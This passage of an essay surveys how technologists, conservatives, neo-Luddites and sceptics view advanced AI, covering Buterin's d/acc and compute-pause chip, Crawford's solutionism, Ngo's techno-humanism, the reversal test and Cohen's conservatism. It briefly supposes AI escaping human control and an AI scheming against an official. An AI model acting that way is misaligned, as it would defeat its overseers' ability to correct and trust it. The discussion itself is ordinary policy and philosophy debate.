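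It makes sense that technology enthusiasts were early to fear advanced AI, because the fear depends on a high opinion of what technology can do. A person who worries that AI might take over must believe that engineers can build a machine cleverer than people, and that such a machine could have enormous effects on the world. Transhumanists already believed both and saw them as reasons for hope. To become worried, they only had to add that the machine might not do what its makers wanted. Some critics regard this whole line of reasoning as a techno-utopian fantasy, even though it predicts a bad outcome.

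Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress to study and promote human progress, argues that most people came to the worry by a different route. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he says the public ignored warnings about AI for years because it didn't believe AI would work. Once people had seen a working demonstration, they needed almost no further convincing, because our culture had already prepared them to think that technology could be dangerous. If he is right, much of the public started with distrust of technology, unlike the early worriers, who had faith in it. The transhumanist history is therefore good evidence of the founders' attitudes to technology, but not of the attitudes of people who joined later.

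### Speeding up the defences

If one technology is dangerous and another protects against it, it matters which arrives first. A vaccine factory that can respond within weeks is much more useful if it is built before someone engineers a virus than after. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", a policy of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. People who favour it don't need a view on whether technology as a whole should go faster or slower.

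Yudkowsky's plan to rush AI ahead of nanotechnology was an early attempt at the same thing. It shows what can go wrong, because he had thought about these dangers more than most people and still chose to rely for protection on the technology he now fears most.

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the policy the slogan "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He sympathised with much of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, whose supporters wanted to speed up all technology, but he proposed d/acc as an alternative. He would speed up open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and software that resists hackers. He would do the same for tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users who normally disagree approve of them. He included "decentralised"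 to rule out defences that depend on trusting whoever is in charge, such as universal surveillance.

Buterin was much vaguer about what to slow down. He wanted AI to remain a tool for now instead of becoming an independent agent. People would then connect to it more and more closely, through means such as brain-computer interfaces, until superintelligence was a combination of humans and machines. But he offered no specific way to stop a company from building an independent agent instead.

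The vagueness may have helped the essay's reception, because it is easier to bring opposing views together before saying whom you would stop. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that later interviewed Buterin, credited him with the rare feat of pleasing both people who wanted to speed AI up and people who feared it. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, said that Buterin had brought together many ideas "often thought to be in tension".

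In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) admits a gap in his plan to build defences. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said the plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away. But if AI as capable as humans might arrive in three years, and superintelligence three years later, they argued, there isn't time to build all the defences, and somebody must also "slow down the bad".

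His first answer is to let people sue for the damage AI does. He would hold users liable first, because they decide how to use a system and would therefore demand systems that do what they ask. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would consider making the companies that build or supply the AI liable as well. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks to cause a disaster, which would give everyone with a power station or a laboratory a reason to secure it.

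If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. One way to make the cut would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stopped it running unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected with any military. Each signature would apply to every such machine in the world, so the signatories couldn't shut down a rival's machines and leave an ally's running. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

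This proposal is surprising from Buterin, who says in the same essay that attempts to slow technology "cannot work forever", because whoever cheats gets ahead. A two-year pause conflicts less with that view, since it doesn't have to work forever. The international switch is harder to reconcile with decentralisation, even with three keys. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments would exempt their own militaries from any safety rule, so his chip would reduce that risk only if militaries accepted it too.

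In 2023, d/acc was mainly a list of things to build. The 2025 version adds an emergency measure that would stop only industrial-scale computing.

### Safety as part of progress

Crawford belongs to the progress movement, a loose group of writers and researchers who think people undervalue scientific and economic growth. He addresses readers who react to talk of AI doom with worry, anger or disgust, and asks them to take AI safety seriously anyway.

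Crawford points out that safety is one of the things progress has achieved. People used to die suddenly from malaria, shipwrecks and mining accidents, and technology removed many of those dangers while adding others. At first, engineers learned about the new dangers from the casualties. Many early X-ray technicians, for example, used unshielded machines and had to have their hands amputated. During the 20th century, people increasingly demanded tests before a product went on sale. Crawford considers this rational, because a slightly dangerous machine matters much more once the rest of life is safe than when cholera might kill you any day. On this view, the seat belt was progress in car technology, just as a better engine was.

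The Roots of Progress founder calls his approach "solutionism". He thinks its followers should look eagerly for risks, unlike complacent optimists, but should aim to solve them rather than to slow or stop progress, as he thinks defeatist pessimists want to. He opposes caution for its own sake. He blames an obsession with safety for stunting nuclear power and delaying medical treatments, and he calls safety "a favorite weapon" of people who oppose new technology. He also has a political reason for his advice. He expects frightened people to adopt some programme, so if technologists don't offer one that lets AI development continue, he thinks somebody else will offer one that stops it.

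Crawford's argument is persuasive about most technology, but his examples don't quite cover the case Yudkowsky fears. Crawford imagines AI running power plants, aircraft and financial markets, where a simple bug could cause a disaster. Engineers could investigate such a disaster and fix the bug, but they couldn't do that after permanently losing control of an AI, so they would need the solution beforehand. "Solutionism" doesn't settle what to do if the AI is ready before the solution is. Anyone who would wait agrees with the people calling for a conditional pause, and the alternative is to accept the risk of losing control.

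Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in 2023. He agreed that techno-optimism had been right for almost all of human history and that people still underrate what technology and free markets can do. But he saw three problems with it: technology has made wars more destructive, allowed cruelty on the scale of factory farming, and left the world more vulnerable to a single reckless or malicious act, such as the release of an engineered virus. He would have remained a techno-optimist despite these problems if it weren't for AI.

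Ngo's reason is that techno-optimism relies on humans choosing what to do with their tools, which people rarely notice. Because humans make those choices, free people with better tools tend to improve the world by human standards. AI agents that make many decisions themselves will push the world towards whatever *they* value. Ngo thought these values would most likely be good, but that nobody understood AI motivation well enough to count on it. He called his alternative "techno-humanism", a name he borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It would put far more scientific effort into understanding human values, institutions and artificial minds, so that people could steer what they build. He compared slower AI progress to braking before a sharp bend.

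Ngo also warned others who worry about AI to be extremely careful with arguments that weigh present harms against risks to humanity's whole future. In theory, even a small risk of that kind outweighs almost any present harm, and people have used similar calculations to justify tyranny and atrocities. He wanted those worried about AI to cooperate with techno-optimists wherever they could.

### Whether the exception is too big

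A serious objection to all these positions is that favouring every technology except advanced AI may mean opposing most of the progress on offer. People who fear advanced AI usually think it would be the most important technology ever invented, and Good's argument implies that it would invent most of the others. Similarly, a man in 1800 who welcomed every new machine as long as it didn't use an engine might sincerely have called himself a friend of invention, but if he had got his way, Britain would have stayed much as it was.

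The objection gets stronger if stopping is less safe than it looks. The forum post *safe stasis fallacy* describes people's tendency to treat stagnation as safer than acceleration, using nuclear power as its example. Campaigners against nuclear power didn't want more coal, but demand for power kept growing, so to the extent that they succeeded, the result was more use of coal. A halt to AI might similarly leave the world with its existing AI, along with diseases and wars that better AI could have helped to prevent.

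Defenders of the exception can reply that if AI is powerful enough to bring most future progress, then an AI that escapes control is powerful enough to end all of it, including the nuclear plants and the cures for ageing. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on its length and on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million avoidable deaths, or 7.5% of the people now alive. The delay would still save more of them than it killed if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. For a one-year delay, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

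Yudkowsky would find either delay easy to justify. Someone who puts the danger at 1% couldn't justify ten years on these figures, and could justify one year only if it removed more than three-quarters of the danger. Counting future generations would make delay look far better, though Ngo distrusts that kind of calculation. Either way, delay has to reduce the danger to be justified. The warning about stasis applies here, because a year in which nobody learned how to control AI would lose lives without reducing the danger.

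Much AI also falls outside the exception. A campaigner can oppose superintelligence and welcome software that reads scans or designs drugs, so the man who rejected engines isn't an exact parallel. How much of the promised progress would still be possible without superintelligence depends on how far such narrower systems can go, which nobody knows yet.

Supporting a restriction on one technology also doesn't normally make someone an enemy of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, point out that private companies in the United States can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be, and that every state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. Few people would call a supporter of the uranium rule an opponent of physics. *the technology bucket error* (2023) argues against lumping technologies together. But a rule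 against a dangerous use of a technology can spread to a useful one, which makes nuclear energy an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky and Soares. Crawford uses it as an example of a technology that safety rules held back for decades.

*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a post sympathetic to delaying AI for safety's sake, warns against helping neo-Luddites merely because they would slow AI down too. It argues that giving up a technologically richer world just to protect workers' incomes isn't worth it. Someone who favours technology in general but fears advanced AI has reason to be careful about allies who oppose other technologies as well.

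The objection is right that if the halt never ended, because nobody could ever meet the condition for lifting it, it might look much like what a technoconservative would have chosen. The people who asked for it would still differ from technoconservatives in what they wanted, but while the danger remains, outsiders have only their word for that, and anyone can promise to welcome a safe machine that doesn't exist. Their views on other technologies are better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of the technologies they champion are unpopular with the readers they hope to persuade. One of these is making human beings more intelligent, the kind of change that someone defending human life as it is would refuse.

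## The conservative case against advanced AI, even if it were safe

Some people would object to advanced AI even if it were completely safe. Most of the philosophy behind their view comes from an older dispute about human enhancement, the use of medicine to make healthy people stronger, cleverer, happier or longer-lived. Bioconservatives, who oppose such changes, usually appeal to dignity, humility or the value of what is given.

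Leon Kass, a doctor and ethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, is one of the best-known defenders of this case. He opens The New Atlantis' *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, an essay from 2003, with a toast to biotechnology and gratitude for its cures. Fight Aging!'s *Leon Kass, Mystic*, a blog post by a strong critic, quotes him as saying "I am not a Luddite". Kass accepts that drugs and implants may have side effects, but he writes that "the big issues have nothing to do with safety". He asks what we should think of these technologies once they work.

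The political philosopher Sandel (2004) uses the same method in *The Case Against Perfection*. He asks readers whether a gene therapy for building muscle would still trouble them if it were no riskier than hard training. Kass and Sandel were writing about bodies and brains, so their arguments need checking before anyone uses them against AI.

### Which arguments carry over to AI

Kass complains that people who talk of mastering nature have mastered only the means of changing it. Someone who can alter anything but doesn't know which alterations are good will pursue whatever he happens to want. This applies almost unchanged to AI, and making AI safe doesn't solve the problem. A superintelligence under perfect human control would give its owners what they asked for, including foolish things, sooner than they could otherwise get them.

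Sandel also objects to the "drive to mastery", but his reason is that it weakens our sense that life is a gift and that our talents aren't wholly our own doing. He thinks parents learn humility, or what the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden", because they can't choose the children they get. If they could choose a child's traits, they would lose that lesson and become responsible for every choice. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also fears for solidarity, because successful people have less reason to share with the unlucky once they regard their talents as achievements.

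Kass agrees with much of this but points out that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so knowing that something is a gift doesn't tell us whether to keep it. He thinks the argument works only if some part of our given nature is also good, and conservatives have to say which part.

Sandel's point about responsibility applies to AI, though much of his case doesn't, because building a clever machine doesn't change anyone's genes. If an AI gave excellent advice on raising children, a mother who ignored it and got something wrong might face the same kind of blame as the short basketball player. AI could weaken solidarity, but it could also strengthen it, because the best surgeon and the best lawyer might be less inclined to think they had earned their position if a machine outdid them both.

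Kass also objects to drugs as a means of improving ourselves. When a frightened person faces what she fears, she can understand how this makes her braver. A pill changes her without her taking any part in it, and "a drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage." But this objection exempts most AI, because Kass says that as long as a technology stays outside our bodies and minds, we can in principle see it working on us and walk away. That is true of one person using a chatbot, but much less so of a patient whose only hospital relies on AI.

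One of his smaller examples applies better to AI. Using a calculator doesn't make him someone who knows arithmetic, and similarly, a student who hands in an AI's essay hasn't learned to write one.

Kass's deepest objection is to the ends. He thinks many good things depend on ageing and dying, including seriousness, the ties between generations and the willingness of the old to make way for the young. He also objects to contentment from a pill, because he thinks happiness comes from doing things well. No music lover, he says, would want the pleasure of Mozart without hearing the music. Kass would object to a cure for ageing whether AI or a human chemist found it, so this part of his case is only indirectly about AI.

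The part about activity is more direct. If people flourish by using their powers, a machine that did everything for them could leave them comfortable but idle. But Kass also says that the best activities, such as loving and learning, need no reward beyond themselves, and people can still do these when someone else does them better, as they can still sing when a neighbour sings better. The loss would be in activities whose point is partly that someone needs them done. If patients would recover faster with a machine, a nurse can keep nursing them only by making them worse off. The invented religious conservative feared something like this for parents and carers, and it is probably the best argument he can take from Kass.

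In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues from the relationship between designers and the person they design. He says that a child can argue with her upbringing but not with genes her parents chose for her. She could never see herself as the sole author of her life, and she and her designers couldn't meet as equals, as democracy requires. Sandel rejects a similar argument about autonomy because no child chooses her genes anyway. Habermas can answer that genes chosen by her parents reflect their plans for her, whereas genes she gets by chance don't reflect anyone's.

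An AI system's developers design its character, and the system has no say. If AI systems had lives of their own to author, Habermas's objection would apply especially strongly to a safe one, because its developers would have built it to accept their control. If they are only tools, the objection doesn't apply. Either way, the objection gives the rest of us no reason to fear for ourselves.

### Conservatives on technology today

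More recent conservative writing has less to say about AI than one might expect. In December 2024 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a paper on human nature and technology by the British writer Mary Harrington. Harrington (2024), in *Imago DEI*, argues that conservatives have long fought the left over values while accepting the technologies that were doing the damage. She thinks they now have to defend the idea that human beings have a stable nature, which Christians express by saying that God made us in his image. Medicine used to depend on that idea, because a doctor needs to know what a healthy body is like before she can restore one. In Harrington's account, the contraceptive pill was the first mainstream treatment to abandon it, since the pill interrupts a healthy function. (Cosmetic surgery is older, so "first" is doubtful.)

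She doesn't reject every enhancement. Steroids for athletes might be acceptable because they develop something human bodies already do, but grafting a robotic exoskeleton onto a sprinter would not be. Her best argument against engineering cleverer children is that the people who want to do it get their idea of excellence from human nature as it is. If they rewrote that nature, their descendants might have different values and might not consider their own intelligence an improvement.

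She mentions AI in one clause, listing the search for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans across the board, among projects that may threaten the image of God. She doesn't explain how it would do so. Her argument about values applies to Istvan's hope of merging with machines, because people would then be changing their own nature, but it has much less force against an AI that doesn't change human nature.

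Some religious conservatives doubt that mastery is a fault. The essay on conservative futurism in The New Atlantis draws on Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, who found two Adams in the Book of Genesis. One is contemplative. The other is told by God to take charge of the world, and gains his dignity by mastering his surroundings. On this reading, the mastery that Kass and Sandel criticise is part of being human. The essay argues that technology should answer to communities and their traditions, so that a town could, for example, refuse new servers it thought would harm its children. A conservative who agreed could still object to superintelligence on the grounds that God told people, not their machines, to take charge of the world.

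Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental campaigner who converted to Orthodox Christianity, goes much further. His 2025 bestseller *Against the Machine* argues that a technological and capitalist order he calls "the Machine" is hollowing out civilisation. Dee (2026), in *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, likes his writing but attributes to him and his circle the view that all or most technology is essentially dehumanising. She replies that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccine eradicated it. She also complains that his framework offers no way to distinguish a cochlear implant, which helps deaf people hear, from a Neuralink chip, which connects a brain to a computer.

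That summary comes from a friendly critic. If it is right, Kingsnorth comes closer to opposing technology in general than any of the four invented signatories does. His objection would then apply to AI whether or not it was safe, but it would give him no reason to single AI out.

### The charge of status quo bias

Critics suspect that bioconservatives are just used to the way things are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to check for this status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

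One of their examples comes from a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same kinds of trade-off between reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep theirs, and only 5.8% wanted to pay for the better one. Unless the two groups happened to have opposite tastes, many of these people were choosing whatever they were used to.

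The reversal test looks for the same pattern in moral arguments.

1. Someone says that increasing a certain quantity, such as human intelligence, would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether reducing it would also make things worse.
3. If the answer is yes, they are claiming that the present amount is better than a little more or a little less, and they owe an explanation.
4. If they can't give one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

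The reasoning is that intelligence could take a wide range of values, and there are very few at which both a small increase and a small decrease would do harm. It would be surprising if our current level happened to be one of those few.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify keeping things as they are. Sometimes changing would cost too much. The metric system may be better than miles and pounds, but switching might still cost Americans more than it's worth. Likewise, making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain. Risk can also justify avoiding a change, if the possible gains are small and the possible losses very large. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change can turn out better than expected as well as worse. The expected losses have to be greater than the expected gains.

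Bostrom and Ord allow two further replies. Evolution may already have found the best level of human intelligence, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. And some philosophers think we should benefit people who exist, or will exist anyway, but have no duty to create happier people or to turn ourselves into different ones. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of the four replies defeats the case for making people somewhat more intelligent.

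Their double reversal test is aimed at people who still appeal to such reasons. Suppose a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and can't be removed, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Nearly everyone would use the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were at the start. It seems absurd to add more poison to prevent that. But if we don't, we accept the higher intelligence along with any costs and risks it brings, and it is hard to see why we should have refused the therapy if there had never been any poison.

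The test has some force against Kass. The council he chaired worried in a report about much longer lives but said it wouldn't wish for shorter ones, and Bostrom and Ord reply that it needs to give an argument for the present length. In his own essay, Kass argues that a good life has a natural shape lasting about three generations: growing up, flourishing, and then watching over one's descendants. That is a reason, but it doesn't support the present length in particular. Three generations take 75 years if people have their children at 25, and 105 years if they have them at 35. So his argument allows longer lives in any society where people have children later.

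Sandel's view may pass the reversal test, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. He thinks parents already control their children too much, so he objects to more control and would welcome less.

### Trying the test on AI

Someone who opposes faster progress in AI but would welcome slower progress is in the same position as Sandel. This person doesn't claim that the present speed is ideal, so they don't show the bias. Most people who want a pause are in this group. Kingsnorth would pass the test even more easily, since he would presumably welcome having far less technology than we have now. Passing shows only that a view is free of this one bias, and the argument for it may still be very bad.

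The test is harder to pass for anyone who would keep AI exactly as capable as it is today, because they must explain why the best level of capability happens to be this year's.

A possible reason is that the danger has a threshold. Suppose AI becomes steadily more useful as it becomes more capable, while the risk of losing control stays close to zero until systems can outwit the people overseeing them, and then rises steeply. The best level of capability would be just below that threshold. This would probably not be exactly today's level, but nobody knows where the threshold is, and today's systems have the advantage that we have already lived with them. If the next step up would bring benefits worth 1 and had a 1% chance of destroying something worth 1,000, the expected loss would be 10, or ten times the gain. Bostrom and Ord's argument from risk would then favour staying where we are.

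This reason can weaken over time. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, the newest model at the time, and developers have since far exceeded it without causing human extinction. Someone who thought the threshold lay just above GPT-4 was either wrong or lucky. If she now places it just above the latest model, and did the same last year, she should say what evidence would persuade her that a further step was safe. If no evidence would, there is again reason to suspect bias. The 2025 statement avoids this difficulty because it sets its limit at superintelligence, regardless of how capable current systems are.

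The double test has little force against people who fear losing control. Suppose a chip shortage is about to make AI systems less capable, and programmers write more efficient software to keep their capabilities the same. When chips become plentiful again, AI will become more capable than before unless someone limits the supply. Limiting it isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water to keep people from getting cleverer would be, and a person who would limit the chips is at least being consistent. Buterin's emergency plan to cut computing power is a similar idea.

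Bostrom and Ord also note in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Superintelligence would be an enormous change. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof.

The test deals with consequences, but a religious conservative may think it wrong to hand the care of children to a machine however well the children turn out. Bostrom and Ord say their method can't fully address such objections, though it can check any claims about consequences that go with them.

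### Keeping things because they exist

Another conservative reply is to admit the bias and defend it. G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher and a Marxist, wanted to separate this part of conservatism from its usual politics. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes an attitude he shares as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it.

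Suppose a town has a good medieval church and an architect offers to put a better one on the same spot. Cohen thinks the townspeople have a reason to refuse, even if they agree the new one would be better. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains his paper, he gives three grounds. The church may matter to people because of their history with it. It may deserve to be valued as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of beauty it holds. And we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape. This bias towards keeping what exists isn't absolute, so a large enough gain could still justify knocking the church down.

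Cohen's argument directly challenges Bostrom and Ord, who call a preference for the status quo a mistake when it leads us to misjudge which outcome is better. He can agree that the new church would be better and still keep the old one. But his argument applies only to particular valuable things, so it doesn't justify every preference for the present. Nobody cherishes an unreliable electricity supply, and it is hard to cherish an average level of intelligence. A conservative who uses the argument against AI has to name the valuable things they want to keep.

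Critics can say that Cohen has turned an ordinary human weakness into a principle. We wouldn't swap the people we love for strangers we would get on with even better, and we are probably happier for it, but perhaps that only shows how attachment affects our judgement. It is less clear why someone with no attachment to the church should want to keep it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of the conservative intuition and defends the one he calls "object-affecting". Roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, but failing to make a replacement isn't bad for the replacement, because it never exists. This resembles the view that we should benefit people who exist but have no duty to create happier ones. Nebel's explanation gives even someone with no attachment to the church a reason to spare it, but only if things can go well or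 badly for a building.

Human care for the sick is plausibly one practice worth conserving as AI advances. If a machine could do it better, Cohen would still see a reason to keep human nurses, but he would have to weigh that reason against the patients' health. It might justify a somewhat slower recovery, but using it to justify letting people die would be much harder.

Cohen's conservatism can give us a reason to enhance human beings, which Kass opposes. Suppose we want to preserve skilled work, government that citizens can understand, and achievements people can call their own. AI threatens all of these if robots replace surgeons and officials defer to software that nobody can follow. A drug or implant that gave surgeons steadier hands and better concentration might let them keep their jobs. Citizens with better memory and reasoning might be able to question an automated decision instead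 of taking it on trust.

The obvious objection to enhancing people with drugs and implants is that a conservative should resist AI instead, which would preserve more of what we have if it were possible. The case for enhancement therefore depends on AI being very hard to stop, and on drugs and implants arriving in time to help. AI has improved much faster than either in the past decade. A conservative could respond that this is a reason to develop the drugs faster, but it is also a reason to slow AI down, and slowing it would reduce the need for the drugs.

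### Whether wanting humanity to survive is conservative

People can fear extinction without being conservatives in Cohen's sense, although they do want to keep something valuable that already exists. Even a philosopher who cared only about producing as much value as possible would usually object to an AI killing eight billion people, since it might put nothing worthwhile in our place.

To find out whether Cohen's conservatism is involved, we need a case in which nobody is killed and humanity's successors are better than we are. Suppose people freely stop having children, everyone alive lives out a good life, and the Earth passes to conscious machines that are kinder and happier than we are. Someone who worried only about violent death and an empty future should be satisfied with this outcome, but someone who still thinks humanity ought to continue, even though its successors would be better,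 has the bias that Cohen defends.

Many people who worry about AI probably feel some of that bias. It doesn't make them technoconservatives, because wanting humanity to continue is different from wanting it to stay as it is. The transhumanist could refuse to hand the Earth to the kinder machines and still hope that her grandchildren live for 500 years with computers in their heads. Kass would agree with her refusal, but he would think that the life she hopes for them gives up much of what is worth keeping.

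## The sceptical case: doubts about who benefits and about what AI can do

Kass assumes that a technology works and asks what we should think of it. Technosceptics don't accept that assumption, whether they doubt the technology's benefits or its capabilities.

Doubt about technology's benefits is much older than computers. According to the philosopher Carl Mitcham, many ancient writers thought technology was necessary but dangerous, an attitude he calls "ancient skepticism". They argued that comfort weakens people's character and that constant change unsettles a community. They accepted that new tools worked but doubted that the tools made anyone better, so their view is closer to Kass's than to a trade union's.

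Modern sceptics about technology's benefits talk less about character and more about power and broken promises. In *Stop the World* (Los Angeles Times, 1992), the writer Jerry Mander asks people to look hard at what technology had promised over the previous century: peace, universal health, economic equality, leisure and joy. He has a point about peace and equality, but health is a poor example, because a vaccine had wiped out smallpox during that century.

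### Taking up the Luddite name

Mander was a leading neo-Luddite, someone who adopts the Luddites' name with approval, usually to object to who controls a technology and who is harmed by it. In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, proposed a programme for neo-Luddites in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (Glendinning 1990). Her first principle is that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", but she then proposes dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer. She argues that computers make people ill, strengthen centralised political power and remove people from direct experience of life. She favours community solar, wind and water power, organic farming, and tools simple enough for their users to understand.

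The principle and the programme are hard to reconcile. Taken literally, a ban on electromagnetic technologies would remove radio and most hospital scanners, and the solar panels probably couldn't be made without the chemical industry. She isn't against technology as such, since she would keep the windmill and the loom. But she rejects most of what people now mean by the word, which is far more than the transhumanist in the first section, who rejects one machine.

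Other neo-Luddites are more willing to compromise. Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, says he enjoys films, electricity and good television, and admires the genius behind the word processor he is typing on. He thinks a neo-Luddite can make these compromises, though he fears that dependence on computers will end in disaster. Glendinning had earlier argued that people who say they couldn't live without a word processor forget the poisoned workers in electronics factories and the corporations that control the databases. She is right that a technology can't be judged only by its convenience to one user, but a full assessment has to include that convenience along with the harms.

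Following Mander, Glendinning also holds that technologies are not neutral tools. Both think television was built to sell things and shape opinion, so a kinder owner wouldn't change it much. The invented trade unionist disagrees, and would keep the machine but change the terms on which people work with it.

In an interview with Salon (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow makes a distinction that helps her case. Automation theorists call a person assisted by a machine a "centaur". Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person made to assist a machine, such as workers at Uber and Amazon, where algorithms drive low pay and surveillance. The same software can produce either. A translator who uses a program to check her draft is a centaur, but she becomes a reverse centaur if her agency cuts her rate and has her correct the program's drafts all day. Doctorow is not proposing to get rid of AI. He wants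 the AI bubble to burst so that people can salvage what is useful from it.

People who call themselves Luddites usually insist that they have thought about it. In 2021, Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* called Luddism "a considered position" rather than a naive feeling. The essay quotes a consulting firm's warning, in a report on AI in healthcare, that too much caution creates "a luddite culture of following the herd". The comparison is odd because the Luddites are best known for breaking machines that everyone else was buying.

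Some advocates of the word "technoscepticism" want it to mean something milder. DISCO Network's *Technoskepticism*, a 2025 book by fourteen scholars and artists, places it between optimism and "outright refusal". Many of the contributors are people of colour or disabled, and they write as people whom technology has often failed or used. One of their examples is Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cancer. A hospital collected her cancer cells for research and a laboratory patented them, and neither felt obliged to tell her family or share the money. The cells were extremely useful, and the complaint is about who benefited from them.

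Their attitude to AI is similarly mixed. They worry that AI will push people towards sameness, yet in one chapter they experiment with it and ask whether it could understand Black culture without turning that culture into something to sell. They also tie scepticism to care, judging whether to adopt or refuse a technology by whether doing so helps people look after each other. This is more an approach to technology than a claim about it, so it is hard to refute. It is equally hard to apply, since two members of the group could share it and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. Their approach does show that a technosceptic can have little in common with Glendinning.

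### What the word "technophobe" does

*Techno-negative* (Dekeyser, 2026) is a long history of people who refused machines. It focuses more on how their opponents dismissed them than on whether they were right. In an extract, *"Technophobe!" A Short History of An Insult*, Dekeyser argues that critics reduce the refusers' frustration, anger, disgust, sadness and boredom to fear, then treat that fear as irrational, so nobody has to answer the refusers' argument.

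He traces the word to the economics journalist Henry Hazlitt, who used it in 1946 against unions trying to protect jobs from automation. If the technophobes were consistent, Hazlitt wrote, they would have to ask why railways should carry freight from New York to Chicago when far more men could carry it on their backs. The remark is rude, but it makes an argument that a union can answer. The union can say that it objects to the speed of a change, or to who bears the cost, and that neither objection commits it to abolishing railways.

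Dekeyser's most disturbing case is MOVE, a mostly Black commune in Philadelphia that rejected electricity, machinery and running water. In 1985 the police dropped a bomb on its house, killing eleven people, five of them children, and starting a fire that burnt out 61 homes. Newspapers had portrayed the members as savages with an irrational fear of progress, and Dekeyser thinks the figure of the technophobe was central to the effort to justify the attack. His evidence shows that this portrayal helped to make the victims seem less human, but it shows less clearly how much the portrayal mattered, because MOVE was also armed and its members took inspiration from the militant Black power movement, which the state was already suppressing.

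He ends by suggesting that people who call others technophobes are themselves afraid of a natural world that might escape their control. Some may be, but here he answers an opinion by diagnosing the person who holds it, which he has just objected to.

His warning applies to people worried about advanced AI as well as to people who refuse machines. "Technophobe" is the wrong word for someone who has estimated a probability of disaster and can say what would lower it, even if her estimate is much too high.

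### If the machine doesn't work

Someone who fears advanced AI can agree about how powerful it will be with a sceptic about its benefits, but not with a sceptic about its capabilities, at least when both are talking about the same system at the same date. Every good argument that AI won't be very capable is also an argument that it won't kill us.

A columnist at Slow Boring argues that few opponents of "doomers" are true enthusiasts. Some, in this account, think AI is a bubble that will burst and may never amount to anything, and many of the more optimistic ones have a milder form of the same doubt. If so, some of the people who call those worried about AI Luddites expect less from the technology than the people they criticise.

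In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) compares a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a service in someone else's church. He found the people friendly and sincere but thought their evidence was "flimsy", resting on faith that bigger models would keep getting better and on personal impressions of progress. Many of the apparent improvements, he wrote, came from design tricks that make users trust a system, and people were mistaking more plausible sentences for thought. Salvaggio makes art from AI's glitches, and in his experience the technology was fragile and "hopelessly stupid".

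He also argues that believing in AGI is itself one of the biggest risks. If officials hear that superhuman AI is six to ten years away, they may assume that today's systems are already good enough for jobs that those systems will do badly. This worry is reasonable, because a busy official could easily remember that AI is powerful and forget that it is supposed to be dangerous, although an official who thought a machine might be scheming against her would have every reason to check its work.

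Salvaggio has another complaint, which applies even if AI is capable. He says people at these meetings want laws to stop AGI from controlling society, but avoid discussing how AI companies might control society because that sounds political. He would rather they talked about the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and led to changes in how companies build cars. Software makers, by contrast, tend to leave users to work out whether a product is safe enough.

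### Two camps, or nine

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer. The first camp thinks AI "is fake and sucks", and the second, in which he included himself, thinks it is "real and dangerous". According to Newton, the first camp believes that language models predict words without understanding them, that making the models bigger brings diminishing returns, and that the limits are permanent. It concludes that the products will never be good enough for most people to pay for.

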